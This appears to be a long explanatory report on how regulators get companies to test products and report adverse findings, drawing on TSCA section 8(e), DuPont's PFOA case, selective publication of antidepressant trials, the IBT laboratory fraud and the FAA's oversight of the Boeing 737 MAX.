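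If the full harm to victims is 150 and the total benefit from the sale is 100, the net benefit to society is 78 when the company tests and 70 when it doesn't. If harm is traced to the company 30% of the time, the company gains 13 by not testing, and its victims bear an average uncompensated loss of 21.

A company has even less reason to test a product that it has been selling for years. Suppose that, if the solvent is harmful, past sales have caused another 150 of harm. A bad test result would raise from 30% to 90% the chance that victims trace this harm to the solvent, which adds 18 to the expected cost of testing. The company's gain from not testing rises from 13 to 31. This is a reason to require tests before a product goes on sale, when the company has no past harm to uncover.

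Some of the tests that developers skip are not worth running. If the chance of harm were 2% instead of 20%, society would get 96 with the test and 97 without it. A company that paid for all the harm it caused would then be right to skip the test.

| Rule, with a 20% chance of harm | Value of testing | Value of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| Victims trace 30% of harm | 78 | 91 |
| Victims trace all harm | 78 | 70 |
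| Company may not sell without testing | 78 | 0 |
| Victims trace 30% of harm, and the government pays 15 for testing | 93 | 91 |

A ban on selling untested products has the strongest effect on the company's decision to test. The company would then pay up to 80 for the test, no matter how unlikely victims were to win in court. Restrictions on untested products have a weaker effect. If they cost the company less than 13 and do not reduce the harm, it still prefers to sell without testing. EPA's restrictions on chemicals with too little data may sometimes leave companies with the same preference, because gloves and ventilation can cost less than an animal study.

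### Choosing when to stop

Even a company that tests can influence the evidence by choosing when to stop. The economists Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani modelled an applicant that pays for research in small steps while the regulator sees each result. The applicant hides nothing, but it stops as soon as the evidence is just good enough to win approval, and it gives up when success looks too unlikely to justify more spending.

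For example, suppose the company and the regulator both start by giving a product a 50% chance of being safe. The regulator will approve it if that estimate reaches 90%, and the company will give up if it falls to 10%. Trial results can't be expected to move the estimate up or down on average, so half of such products reach 90% and half fall to 10%. Of every 100 products, the regulator approves 50, of which five are dangerous. Another trial might expose some of those five, but the company has no reason to pay for a trial that could only make it lose the approval.

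If the regulator insisted on 95% and the company still gave up at 10%, the regulator would approve about 47 products, of which two or three would be dangerous. The number of safe products approved would hardly change. Research would take longer and cost more, and some companies might give up sooner or never start. Henry and Ottaviani found that when research is expensive enough, society can do better by giving the applicant more authority.

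The regulator in their model understands that the applicant may stop its trial early, and allows for it. A regulator that overlooks this can make worse mistakes. If a company checks its trial of an ineffective drug at five evenly spaced points, and stops the first time the result passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance, the drug has about a 14% chance of passing. Regulators can prevent this by making the company fix the size of the trial in advance, or by setting a stricter standard for early results.

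### Required tests, stricter liability and rewards

The best evidence that requirements work comes from comparing products under different rules. In the National Research Council's 1984 study, as Wagner reports it, the share of substances with no toxicity information was:

| Type of substance | No toxicity information |
|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 25% |
| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 38% |
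| Food additives | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 56% |
| Industrial chemicals | 76–82%, depending on production volume |

Drugs, pesticides and food additives, which generally had to be tested before sale, had more data than industrial chemicals. Revenue may explain part of the difference, since a successful drug can earn enough to pay for a great deal of research. The FDA's 2008 rule on diabetes drugs is more direct evidence that requirements lead to more testing, because companies seldom ran large heart trials before the rule and did so after it.

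But companies don't always run required tests, and the council blamed most of the gaps in the data on this rather than on badly designed tests. Regulators also have to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test fire resistance but not whether the smoke was toxic.

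There is much less evidence that stricter liability leads to more safety testing. Wagner wrote in 1997 that nobody seemed to have studied its effect on tests for slow-developing harms. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that, among American manufacturers, higher liability costs were associated with more research spending up to a point, and with less when the costs were very high. Their measure covered all research and development, so a company could have spent more on new products without studying the dangers of its old ones.

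Higher damages can also fail to make a company test if it cannot afford to pay them. In the worked example, at 30% tracing, the company would choose to test only if the payment exceeded about 367. If it has only 300, no court award can be large enough. Courts could instead make it easier to sue a company that skipped basic tests, which would raise *q* rather than *L*, but some companies would then pay for illnesses their products did not cause.

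Rewarding companies for testing avoids the problem of proving harm. In the worked example, a payment of just over 13 would be enough to persuade the company to run the test, provided the company received it whatever the result. A reward only for good results would have to be larger, and it would encourage companies to choose tests their products were likely to pass.

In 1997, Congress created a reward of this kind for drug studies in children. Companies had often tested their drugs only in adults, although doctors also gave them to children. A company that carried out the paediatric studies the FDA requested could now receive six more months of protection from generic competitors, even if the studies showed that the drug did not work in children. Because the FDA specified the studies, companies could not claim the reward for an easy test of their own choosing.

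Companies responded, but the reward was poorly matched to the cost of the studies. Jennifer Li and colleagues examined nine of the drugs in 2007. The median cost of the studies was about $12 million, and the median gain to the company after costs was about $134 million, with results ranging from a loss of about $9 million to a gain of more than $500 million. The extra protection was worth most on drugs with large sales to adults, whether or not children needed them. Patients and insurers paid for it through six more months of high prices.

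The median company would probably have run the studies for a much smaller reward. A cash payment tied to the cost of the studies would be cheaper, but Congress would have to budget for it. In 2003 Congress also began requiring studies of certain new drugs in children, so later improvements in paediatric data can't all be credited to the reward. Extra protection didn't help with old drugs that already faced generic competition, and for those Congress had set up a programme in 2002 that let the National Institutes of Health pay for the studies.

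## Why adverse findings go unreported, and what reporting duties do

When a company tests its product and gets an adverse finding, the regulator learns of it only if the company reports it, and people outside the agency may never learn of it.

Suppose a company runs five trials of the same size for a new antidepressant. On a depression scale, patients on the drug improve by 5, 4, 1, 0 and 0 points more than patients on a placebo, an average benefit of 2 points. If the company withholds the three weak trials from the FDA, the agency will estimate the benefit at 4.5 points. If the company submits them only after approval, the FDA will make the same mistake but can correct it later.

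The company might instead send the FDA all five trials and publish only the best two. The FDA would then know that the drug's benefit is 2 points, while doctors who read the journals would think it is 4.5. The company might also publish one of the failed trials but write mostly about sleep, which happened to improve, so that doctors would count three successes in three trials.

Withholding or delaying a result usually breaks a duty to report it to the regulator. Until this century, publishing only selected results often broke no law. A misleading article is hard to punish because every number in it may be true.

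### Section 8(e) and its pesticide counterpart

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act addresses both the withholding and the delay of adverse findings. It applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical, even one that has been on sale for decades. They must inform EPA "immediately" when they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, unless they know that EPA already has it. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) reprints the wording of this duty.

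In practice "immediately" means 30 calendar days. Until 2003 it meant 15 working days, according to EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*. The duty covers information a company has or knows, but does not require it to look for more.

The company first judges whether a result qualifies. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) tells companies to weigh how serious the effect is against how likely it is. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure they need before they report, and cancer or birth defects in animals can be reportable without any evidence of exposure. Companies should not wait for proof or a full risk assessment, and they should not consider the chemical's economic benefits. If rats that breathed the solvent developed significantly more tumours, its maker would have to report this even if it believed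 no worker would ever breathe enough to be harmed.

EPA's enforcement cases showed that some companies weighed a worrying result against their other evidence, decided that it did not matter and did not report it. A toxicologist can reach that conclusion honestly, because some tumours in rats have no bearing on people. But the toxicologist's employer benefits from the conclusion, and EPA can't check it if the company doesn't report the result.

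Companies must report substantial risks, but EPA's guidance on what counts as one also does not bind them, as EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* explains. Pollution is especially difficult to judge. Under EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003), a company that finds a chemical in water or soil must report it only if it also has information that significant exposure has occurred or is substantially likely. EPA promised a draft update to the guidance for 2026, and lawyers told Bloomberg Law's *EPA to Revise Guidance on Chemical Risk Reports Companies Submit* (2026) that companies could use a comment period that spring to ask for clearer rules.

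Section 6(a)(2) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act similarly requires a company with a registered pesticide to report further factual information about its "unreasonable adverse effects". That phrase is as vague as "substantial risk", but EPA's binding regulations specify what it covers. A company has 30 days to report a toxicity study if, compared with the studies EPA already has, the study shows harm in a different organ, at a lower dose, after a shorter exposure, more often or in another species. It has 15 days to report a human death and can report minor incidents in batches.

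Suppose EPA's file on a pesticide contains a study showing liver damage in rats at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If a new study shows the same damage at 20 milligrams, the company must report it, whether or not its toxicologists think 20 milligrams matters. If information fits none of the specific rules, the company must consider whether EPA might see it as a reason to reconsider the pesticide's approval, whatever the company itself thinks of the risk.

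This is a better trigger than the one in section 8(e), but it depends on EPA having a file of earlier studies to compare a new result with, and most industrial chemicals have no such file. Precise rules also need enforcement. In the 1990s EPA fined Dow's pesticide business more than $700,000 for failing to pass on about 250 reports of poisoning by the insecticide chlorpyrifos.

### The amnesty of 1991

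By 1991 EPA suspected that companies were holding many results they should have reported under section 8(e). Companies complained that the high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. In February EPA therefore offered the Compliance Audit Program to any company that would search its files and hand over what it found. The company would pay $15,000 for each unreported study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other unreported study, up to a total of $1 million. EPA would seek no further penalty for those late reports.

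This was closer to a discount than an amnesty, because companies had to accept that each unreported study was a violation, which would count against them in any later case. But the cap favored the companies with the most violations. A company reached the maximum penalty at 167 unreported animal studies and paid nothing more for any beyond that, so one with 1,000 paid an average of $1,000 per study.

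EPA soon moved the original deadline from October 1991 to the end of February 1992. In all, 123 companies took part, and EPA received about 10,500 notices. It received only about 5,600 others between January 1977, when the duty began, and June 2005.

If those ordinary notices had arrived at a steady rate, EPA would have had about 2,700 of them when the amnesty began. The amnesty would then have produced nearly four unreported results for every one that companies had reported unprompted. The true ratio could be lower, because companies that had reached the cap could include doubtful studies without paying more, or higher, because companies that did not take part may also have had unreported results. Either way, compliance in the first 14 years was probably very poor. The count does not show how much of this was deliberate, since some of the studies may have sat forgotten in files for years.

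Reporting has since increased. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* gives a total of 25,222 notices by mid-December 2025, or about 450 a year since mid-2005. Before then, excluding the amnesty, there were fewer than 200 a year. EPA's latest estimate is 552 a year, up from 343 in the previous one. The increase may be due to companies becoming more honest or doing more testing.

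Only about 35 companies send these notices in a year. EPA says nearly all the notices come from large and medium-sized companies, because they can afford the toxicity tests that produce most reportable results. A company that chooses not to test has no such results to report.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont joined the amnesty and settled its part in October 1996. It still had not told EPA about a 1981 result on PFOA, a chemical it had used since 1951 to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia.

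EPA described this history in a memo justifying its later settlement with DuPont. In 1981 DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies, and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. In 1987 it understood that drinking water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than its own guideline of one part per billion, and it confirmed this in 1988 and 1991. In May 1997 EPA asked DuPont, under the plant's hazardous-waste permit, for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later but left out the 1981 result.

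EPA learned of the result in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents while suing the company on behalf of local residents. The agency filed its first complaint in July 2004. Within about a month, DuPont had new blood tests from twelve people living near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with about five for the average American. DuPont missed the 30-day deadline for reporting these results too, and EPA again got them from Bilott.

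During settlement talks, DuPont sent EPA 41 boxes of documents. EPA had already seen most of the contents, but it found three 1997 rat studies on related chemicals that it should already have received. EPA eventually alleged eight violations, seven of them under section 8(e).

DuPont argued in its defence that EPA already had similar results from animals and that the human data only confirmed them. EPA replied that the result was highly significant because the agency had no human data on this point. EPA's argument was stronger, since letting companies withhold human evidence that agreed with animal evidence would deprive regulators of the information they most need.

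In a 2005 settlement with EPA, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on research into how its products break down and on science teaching in local schools. EPA said the penalty was the largest civil administrative penalty in its history. DuPont did not admit guilt or liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

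The law appeared to allow a far larger penalty. The maximum for failing to report the 1981 result alone was $183.8 million, at $25,000 to $27,500 a day for nearly 20 years. But EPA feared that a judge would accept one or more of DuPont's legal arguments.

| If the judge had decided that | Maximum penalty for the 1981 result |
|---|---|
| EPA was right on every point | $183.8 million |
| Only the last five years before the complaint counted | $16.6 million |
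| The silence had not directly disrupted EPA's work | $6.1 million |
| Both of these limits applied | About $0.55 million |
| EPA had brought the case too late | Nothing |

The drinking-water charge was weaker still, partly because of the amnesty. EPA had issued so many notices, waivers and amendments that the judge could not tell whether the agency had given up its right to punish companies for failing to report pollution.

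The full $16.5 million settlement equaled about six days of DuPont's profit from PFOA products, which Nathaniel Rich put at about $1 billion a year in The New York Times Magazine in 2016. EPA nevertheless concluded, using its usual method for reporting violations, that DuPont had gained much less from not reporting than it paid. That could be true if the gain was only the saved cost of reporting, but it is much less plausible if the gain includes even a small part of the sales DuPont might have lost.

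Nobody knows how much that would have been. EPA does not have to act on a notice, and in 1981 it would have needed strong evidence to restrict a chemical already in use. But local people could have stopped drinking the water years earlier if they had known what was in it.

Private lawsuits cost DuPont much more than the penalty did. It set aside $108 million for the residents' case, and medical monitoring could have cost up to $235 million more, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DuPont fined $16.5 million by the EPA [US Environmental Protection Agency]*. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,500 further claims. EPA's case still seems to have changed how other companies behaved, as the agency noted a significant increase in section 8(e) notices after it filed its first complaint.

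### Antidepressants at the FDA and in the journals

In the PFOA case, the regulator did not have the adverse finding. With antidepressants, the regulator had the findings and most doctors did not.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) is the best-known study of this problem. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, led the research. His team collected the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. They then searched for a published article on each trial and compared the article's main result with the FDA's verdict.

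| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published in line with the verdict | Published as a success despite the verdict | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 48 apparent successes in 51 trials (94%), while the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%).

In the journals, the drugs also looked more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations, to compare trials that used different scales. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. If patients' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the average advantage was about 2.5 points in the FDA's data and 3.3 in the journals.

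The study cannot show who was responsible for the missing articles. Companies may not have written them, or journals may have rejected them as dull. Journals are harder to blame for the 11 trials that were published as successes, because the authors chose which results to emphasise. Some of those cases may involve honest disagreement, since the FDA judged 12 of the 36 unfavourable trials "questionable" rather than negative.

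The results reflect well on the FDA as a judge of evidence. A company must send the FDA its plan before it starts a drug trial in the United States, and its application for approval must include failed trials as well as successful ones. The FDA therefore knew about the negative trials when it approved these drugs. It also had grounds for approving them, because each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when the researchers combined all of that drug's trials.

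After the FDA ruled on a drug, doctors still had to decide whether a patient with mild depression should take a drug at all, and which one. They were relying on a published literature that exaggerated the benefits. The FDA had the correct figures but did little to bring them to doctors' attention. For the older drugs, outsiders often had to request the FDA's reviews.

Publication has since improved. In 2022 Turner's team repeated the study with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Half of the trials were unfavourable, and journals accurately reported nearly half of those, compared with about a tenth of the unfavourable trials of the older drugs.

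### Registering trials before they begin

One likely reason for the improvement is that companies now find it harder to hide a trial. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed trials in which its antidepressant Paxil failed to help depressed children. The company settled for $2.5 million without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to post trial results online. The same year, the editors of leading medical journals said they would publish a new trial only if its sponsor had entered it in a public register before enrolling patients.

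In 2007, Congress required sponsors to register most drug trials after the earliest phase. The sponsor must describe the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and name the main outcome it will measure. It must post the results there within a year of the last measurement of that outcome, though it can usually get up to two more years if the drug is not yet approved.

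Registration makes withholding, delay, selective publication and misleading articles easier to detect. Anyone can see on the register's website when results are missing or late. If a company publishes only its best trials, readers can find the others. If it registers depression scores as the main outcome but emphasises sleep in the article, readers can spot the switch. But these problems come to light only if someone checks. When Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals, they found that only nine had reported exactly the outcomes specified in advance.

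Many sponsors still break the rules on reporting results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of these trials and at some point for 64%. An earlier study of trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 had found that only 13% reported on time, although the two studies defined lateness slightly differently. In the European Union's register, about half of the trials whose results were due by early 2018 had posted them.

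Drug companies did better at reporting results than universities and hospitals in both places. In the European data, commercial sponsors had reported results for 68% of their trials, and other sponsors for 11%. A university rarely has a drug to protect, so many of its missing results are probably due to neglect, which regular reminders could fix.

The American law allows fines of $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, for sponsors that ignore a warning. The FDA did not issue its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

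Some evidence suggests that registration affects trial results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Only two of the 25 later trials did, after investigators had begun registering their main outcomes in advance. Better standard care may explain part of the fall, because it makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect. But the drop from 57% to 8% is so large that some of the earlier successes probably arose because investigators were free to choose an outcome afterwards.

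### Making it costly to stay silent

A company deciding whether to hide a result can compare the profit it would protect, *G*, with the penalty, *P*, multiplied by the chance, *d*, that someone finds out. Reporting the result costs less than hiding it only if *dP* > *G*.

EPA's penalties have often been too low to pass this test. EPA generally divides the daily maximum by 30 for a serious violation of section 8(e) that does not directly disrupt the agency's work. At the old maximum of $25,000 a day, the penalty comes to about $304,000 a year. If hiding a study protects $5 million of profit a year for ten years, and the company sees a 20% chance of discovery, it would gain $50 million and expect to pay about $600,000. Even the full daily rate, about $91 million over the ten years, would deter the company only if it thought discovery more likely than not. A five-year limit on penalties weakens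 deterrence further, because the total stops growing after five years.

Criminal penalties can be larger. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to failing to report safety data about Avandia, its diabetes drug, to the FDA. The missing data included two studies the company had run in response to European regulators' concerns about heart risks. It paid about $243 million for this offence, roughly one month of the drug's peak sales.

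Raising penalties also has drawbacks. Companies that fear them may send EPA every trivial result, which makes the important ones harder to find. A company that has already missed the deadline may decide it is too late to report. Lower penalties for voluntary late reports encourage such companies to come forward, as the 1991 programme showed, but companies that expect another amnesty have a reason to wait for it. EPA described the 1991 programme as a one-time offer. It later used an audit with capped penalties in a single case, in which Hewlett-Packard paid the maximum of $600,000, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*.

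A better chance of detection avoids most of these drawbacks, and often only employees can provide it. The duty to report under section 8(e) falls on the company, and it can also fall on individual employees if the company lacks a proper internal reporting procedure. EPA's *Reporting Requirements* states that, under such a procedure, the company must tell an employee who raises a finding whether it sent the finding to EPA. If it didn't, it must also tell the employee that they have a legal right to report the finding directly. This rule is sensible because a toxicologist who hears nothing back may assume that someone else has dealt with the matter.

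The law protects that right only weakly. An employee punished for reporting can seek reinstatement and back pay, but has only 30 days to complain to the Labor Department. People who expose fraud against the federal government, by contrast, can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, which may be enough to make up for a lost career. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower protection among its main recommendations for AI developers.

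American chemical law has no equivalent of the trial register, so EPA can't tell that a study is missing if it never knew the study had begun. The European Union has introduced one for pesticides and food additives. Since March 2021, both the company and the laboratory have had to notify the European Food Safety Authority before starting a study meant to support an application. If the company later omits a notified study without a good reason, the authority can treat the application as invalid, and the company faces a delay of about six months after it supplies the missing results. The authority can find the gap without a whistleblower or a lawsuit, and the company has a financial reason to report the results because withholding them delays its sales.

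## How regulators check the data they are given

The European register can show that a company has left out a study, but not whether the studies it sent are accurate. Suppose the solvent's maker sends EPA a study in which rats breathed the vapour for 90 days, and states in the summary that their livers stayed healthy. EPA could check that claim in five ways, from the simplest to the most thorough.

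| Check | What it might reveal | What it would miss | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the summary | The dose, route or length was wrong for the question | Anything the company left out | Hours |
| Read the full report | Six of the 20 rats on the highest dose had enlarged livers, which the company blamed on an infection | Errors in calculations that the report doesn't show | Days or weeks |
| Re-analyse the raw data | The result depends on leaving out four rats that died early | False entries in the data | Weeks or months |
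| Inspect the laboratory | The laboratory bought extra rats to replace dead ones and didn't say so | Honest mistakes that left no trace in the records | Days on site, after weeks of planning |
| Repeat the test | The first result was false, mistaken or lucky | Harm that a study of this design can't show, such as cancer after two years | Most of a year |

Regulators can afford the expensive checks for only a small share of studies. These checks can still improve the other studies, because a laboratory that can't predict which study an inspector will examine has a reason to keep accurate records for all of them.

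Brundage and colleagues propose a similar way of grading audits of AI companies, with four levels. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

For years American regulators approved products using reports from Industrial Bio-Test (IBT), a laboratory near Chicago that had made up some of its results. IBT was the largest private testing laboratory in the country. It ran about 22,000 toxicology studies, or 35% to 40% of all such tests, according to *Ashamed to Put My Name to It* (2023), a history of the case.

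FDA inspectors uncovered the fraud in 1976. Monsanto's *Testing fraud* (2005) describes their visit as a routine inspection, while RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a training course on research quality, says that inconsistencies in the safety data prompted it. The inspectors compared IBT's reports with its own records and found that they didn't match. They also found animals in unhealthy conditions, incomplete data and invented records.

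EPA then ordered an audit of every IBT study that supported a pesticide registration. The auditors judged that more than two-thirds of the studies they examined were invalid. They rejected some of the original studies of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, and Monsanto repeated them all. In October 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and making false statements to the government. One had worked for Monsanto before and after his time at the laboratory.

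The number of approvals that depended on false data is harder to establish. EPA (1983) states only that it had registered "some pesticides" using IBT's data, and that many of these products needed lengthy retesting. ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of industry testing, says the case cast doubt on 15% of all pesticides used in the United States. The share that EPA should have refused was probably much smaller, since a faked study can reach a correct conclusion by luck. But nobody could tell which pesticides were safe until the new studies came in, and EPA generally let the pesticides stay on sale until then.

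### What good laboratory practice can prove

The scandal led to rules known as good laboratory practice. The FDA's version took effect in June 1979, and the EPA issued its own in 1983 for tests of pesticides and industrial chemicals. A laboratory must write down its plan before a study starts, put a named scientist in charge, calibrate its equipment and keep the raw data. A quality assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, must check their work. Anyone inventing a study under these rules would also have to invent feeding records, weights, tissue samples and signatures that agree with one another.

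The rules work better if inspectors sometimes check the records. GAO found that from 2009 to 2013, EPA inspected between 51 and 80 of an estimated 1,400 pesticide-testing laboratories a year. At that rate, EPA would inspect the average laboratory once every 18 to 27 years. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists only 44 laboratory inspections. Inspectors found problems in half of them, such as missing written procedures or uncalibrated equipment, but nothing serious enough for official action.

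The rules have not ended fraud. In the 1990s, EPA discovered that Craven Laboratories, a Texas company that measured pesticide residues on crops, had been falsifying results.

The rules are meant to show that a laboratory did the study it described, so even thorough inspections cannot establish whether it was the right study to do. A 28-day feeding study, even if perfectly run, would give regulators little information about the effects of breathing the solvent for years.

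When regulators choose between studies, they can forget that careful records are of little use if the test itself is insensitive. In the 2000s American and European authorities relied heavily on two industry-funded studies of BPA, a chemical in some plastics, partly because both followed the record-keeping rules of good laboratory practice. Academic scientists objected in 2009 that one of the studies had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen, the hormone that BPA imitates. But the authorities had some reason to be cautious about academic studies with more sensitive methods, because these often lacked the records a regulator would need to check them.

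### Re-analysing a drug trial

Companies that apply to the FDA to sell a new drug normally send each patient's results as well as their own analysis. This lets FDA staff test whether the company's conclusion depends on how it analyzed the data.

Suppose a company gives a new drug to 200 patients and a placebo to another 200. Fifty patients stop taking the drug because it makes them sick, and 60 of the other 150 (40%) improve. Ten patients stop taking the placebo, and 57 of the other 190 (30%) improve. The company reports a ten-point advantage among patients who finished the trial. If an FDA statistician counts everyone who dropped out as a failure, the rates are 30% and 28.5%, and the advantage shrinks to 1.5 points.

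Disagreements over which patients to count are a normal part of a review, according to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived FDA handbook. Slides from PharmaSUG (2023), a conference for statistical programmers, describe a team of FDA analysts who try to reproduce companies' results and check the quality of their data. In an older account from the National Academies, such desk audits often took up half or more of the time that medical and statistical reviewers spent on an application.

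Re-analysis can raise a false alarm. In 2010 an FDA reviewer checked several hundred patient records from the long heart trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. He found that mistakes in how the trial had handled cases favoured rosiglitazone about four times as often as the older drugs it was compared with. This was a good reason to distrust the trial, but a re-examination by Duke University largely confirmed its result.

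A regulator can also use re-analysis to support a weak application. Choosing an analysis after seeing the results can mislead a regulator as easily as a company. The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG, examined 24 drugs that the FDA had approved through a faster route for serious diseases, and had concerns about three. For two of the three, the FDA had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan.

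European regulators rely more on the company's analysis. RAPS (2022) reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does not routinely require raw data and works from the company's summaries and study reports. The agency can ask for the data if it has doubts. In 2022 it began a pilot in which companies volunteered their raw data, and by June 2025 the pilot had covered ten applications.

In EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, 83% of the participants who answered a survey said having the data was useful. They thought it helped most with complicated applications and with drugs whose benefits might not outweigh their risks. They also reported that European agencies needed more people who could do statistical programming. The European Commission has proposed a law under which companies would submit patient data with every initial application.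 In *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, Psarelli (2025) expected the law to take effect in 2028 or later.

The lack of raw data doesn't seem to have led Europe to very different decisions. The two agencies eventually agreed on 98% of the 107 new-drug applications that both decided between 2014 and 2016. But most companies want to sell in the United States as well, so they prepare their European applications knowing that the FDA will see the data. If the FDA stopped asking for it, European regulators might find company reports less reliable.

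### Visiting the places where trials happen

FDA staff can re-analyse a company's data correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if a doctor invented patients. To catch this, inspectors visit hospitals and clinics and compare the data with medical records, consent forms and drug supplies.

The FDA leaves many trial sites uninspected. No law requires these inspections, and one application can include hundreds of doctors running trial sites. GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024) reports 976 inspections of clinical drug research in fiscal year 2017, 477 in 2021 and 537 in 2022. The pandemic and a shortage of inspectors caused the fall. The closest comparable figure for 2024, from FDA statistics, is 663, about two-thirds of the 2017 peak.

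| Year | Clinical research inspections for drugs |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 976 |
| 2019 | 891 |
| 2021 | 477 |
| 2022 | 537 |
| 2024 | 663 (counted by the date the FDA classified the result) |

FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 590 inspections and remote assessments of companies, contractors, doctors and ethics boards in 2025. Inspectors' findings went into 141 reports for the staff who decide on drug applications, and the office says it delivered all the reports on new drugs by their goal dates. Between 2018 and mid-2023, by contrast, the FDA failed to finish about 30% of one common type of inspection in the time requested.

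Inspections of a few sites can easily miss false data. If ten of a trial's 100 sites have false data and the FDA inspects three at random, it has about a 27% chance of visiting at least one of them. If only one site has false data, the chance is 3%. The FDA's analysts therefore use the raw data to look for sites that enrolled unusually many patients or reported unusual results, rather than choosing sites at random.

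An inspection caught false data in a safety trial of Ketek, an antibiotic. In 2002 the FDA inspected the doctor who had enrolled the most patients, more than 400 of about 24,000. Many of their records turned out to be false, and she later went to prison. Yet in January 2003 the FDA presented the trial to its outside advisers without telling them about the problem, because a criminal investigation was under way. The agency later set the trial aside and approved Ketek in 2004, relying partly on reports from countries where it was already on sale. After cases of severe liver damage, the FDA withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses in 2007.

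Of the 609 inspections of doctors that the FDA classified in 2024, across all types of product, 15 found serious violations. This might mean that most trials are sound, or that the FDA is reluctant to call a violation serious. GAO interviewed only 15 of about 100 inspectors, and several complained that their findings did not lead to tougher classifications. The classifications also understate how useful inspections are, because a reviewer can exclude a site's data even if the doctor broke no rule.

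### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FDA's inspectors work for the government. In aviation, the government lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking.

Before airlines can fly a new model of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that its design meets safety standards. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA can let a manufacturer set up a unit whose members are paid by the manufacturer but review designs and test results on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw it.

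The FAA chooses how much of each project to delegate. The Boeing 737 MAX had 87 certification plans, each explaining how Boeing would show that some part of the aircraft met the rules. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA delegated 28 of these plans at first and had delegated 79 by November 2016.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward. The engines tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

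| | First version | Version from March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| When it could act | High speed | High and low speed |
| Largest movement each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| What triggered it | A steep angle to the airflow and high g-force | A steep angle to the airflow |

The angle reading came from a single sensor, so in the new version a fault in that sensor could make the software push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and push it down again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

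Boeing had assumed in its original safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation. It did not send the FAA new certification documents describing the stronger version. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not, so they were working from an old description.

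Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep training requirements low, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX. It asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots, the only person to stand trial.

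### What the investigations found

A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down after receiving false readings from one sensor.

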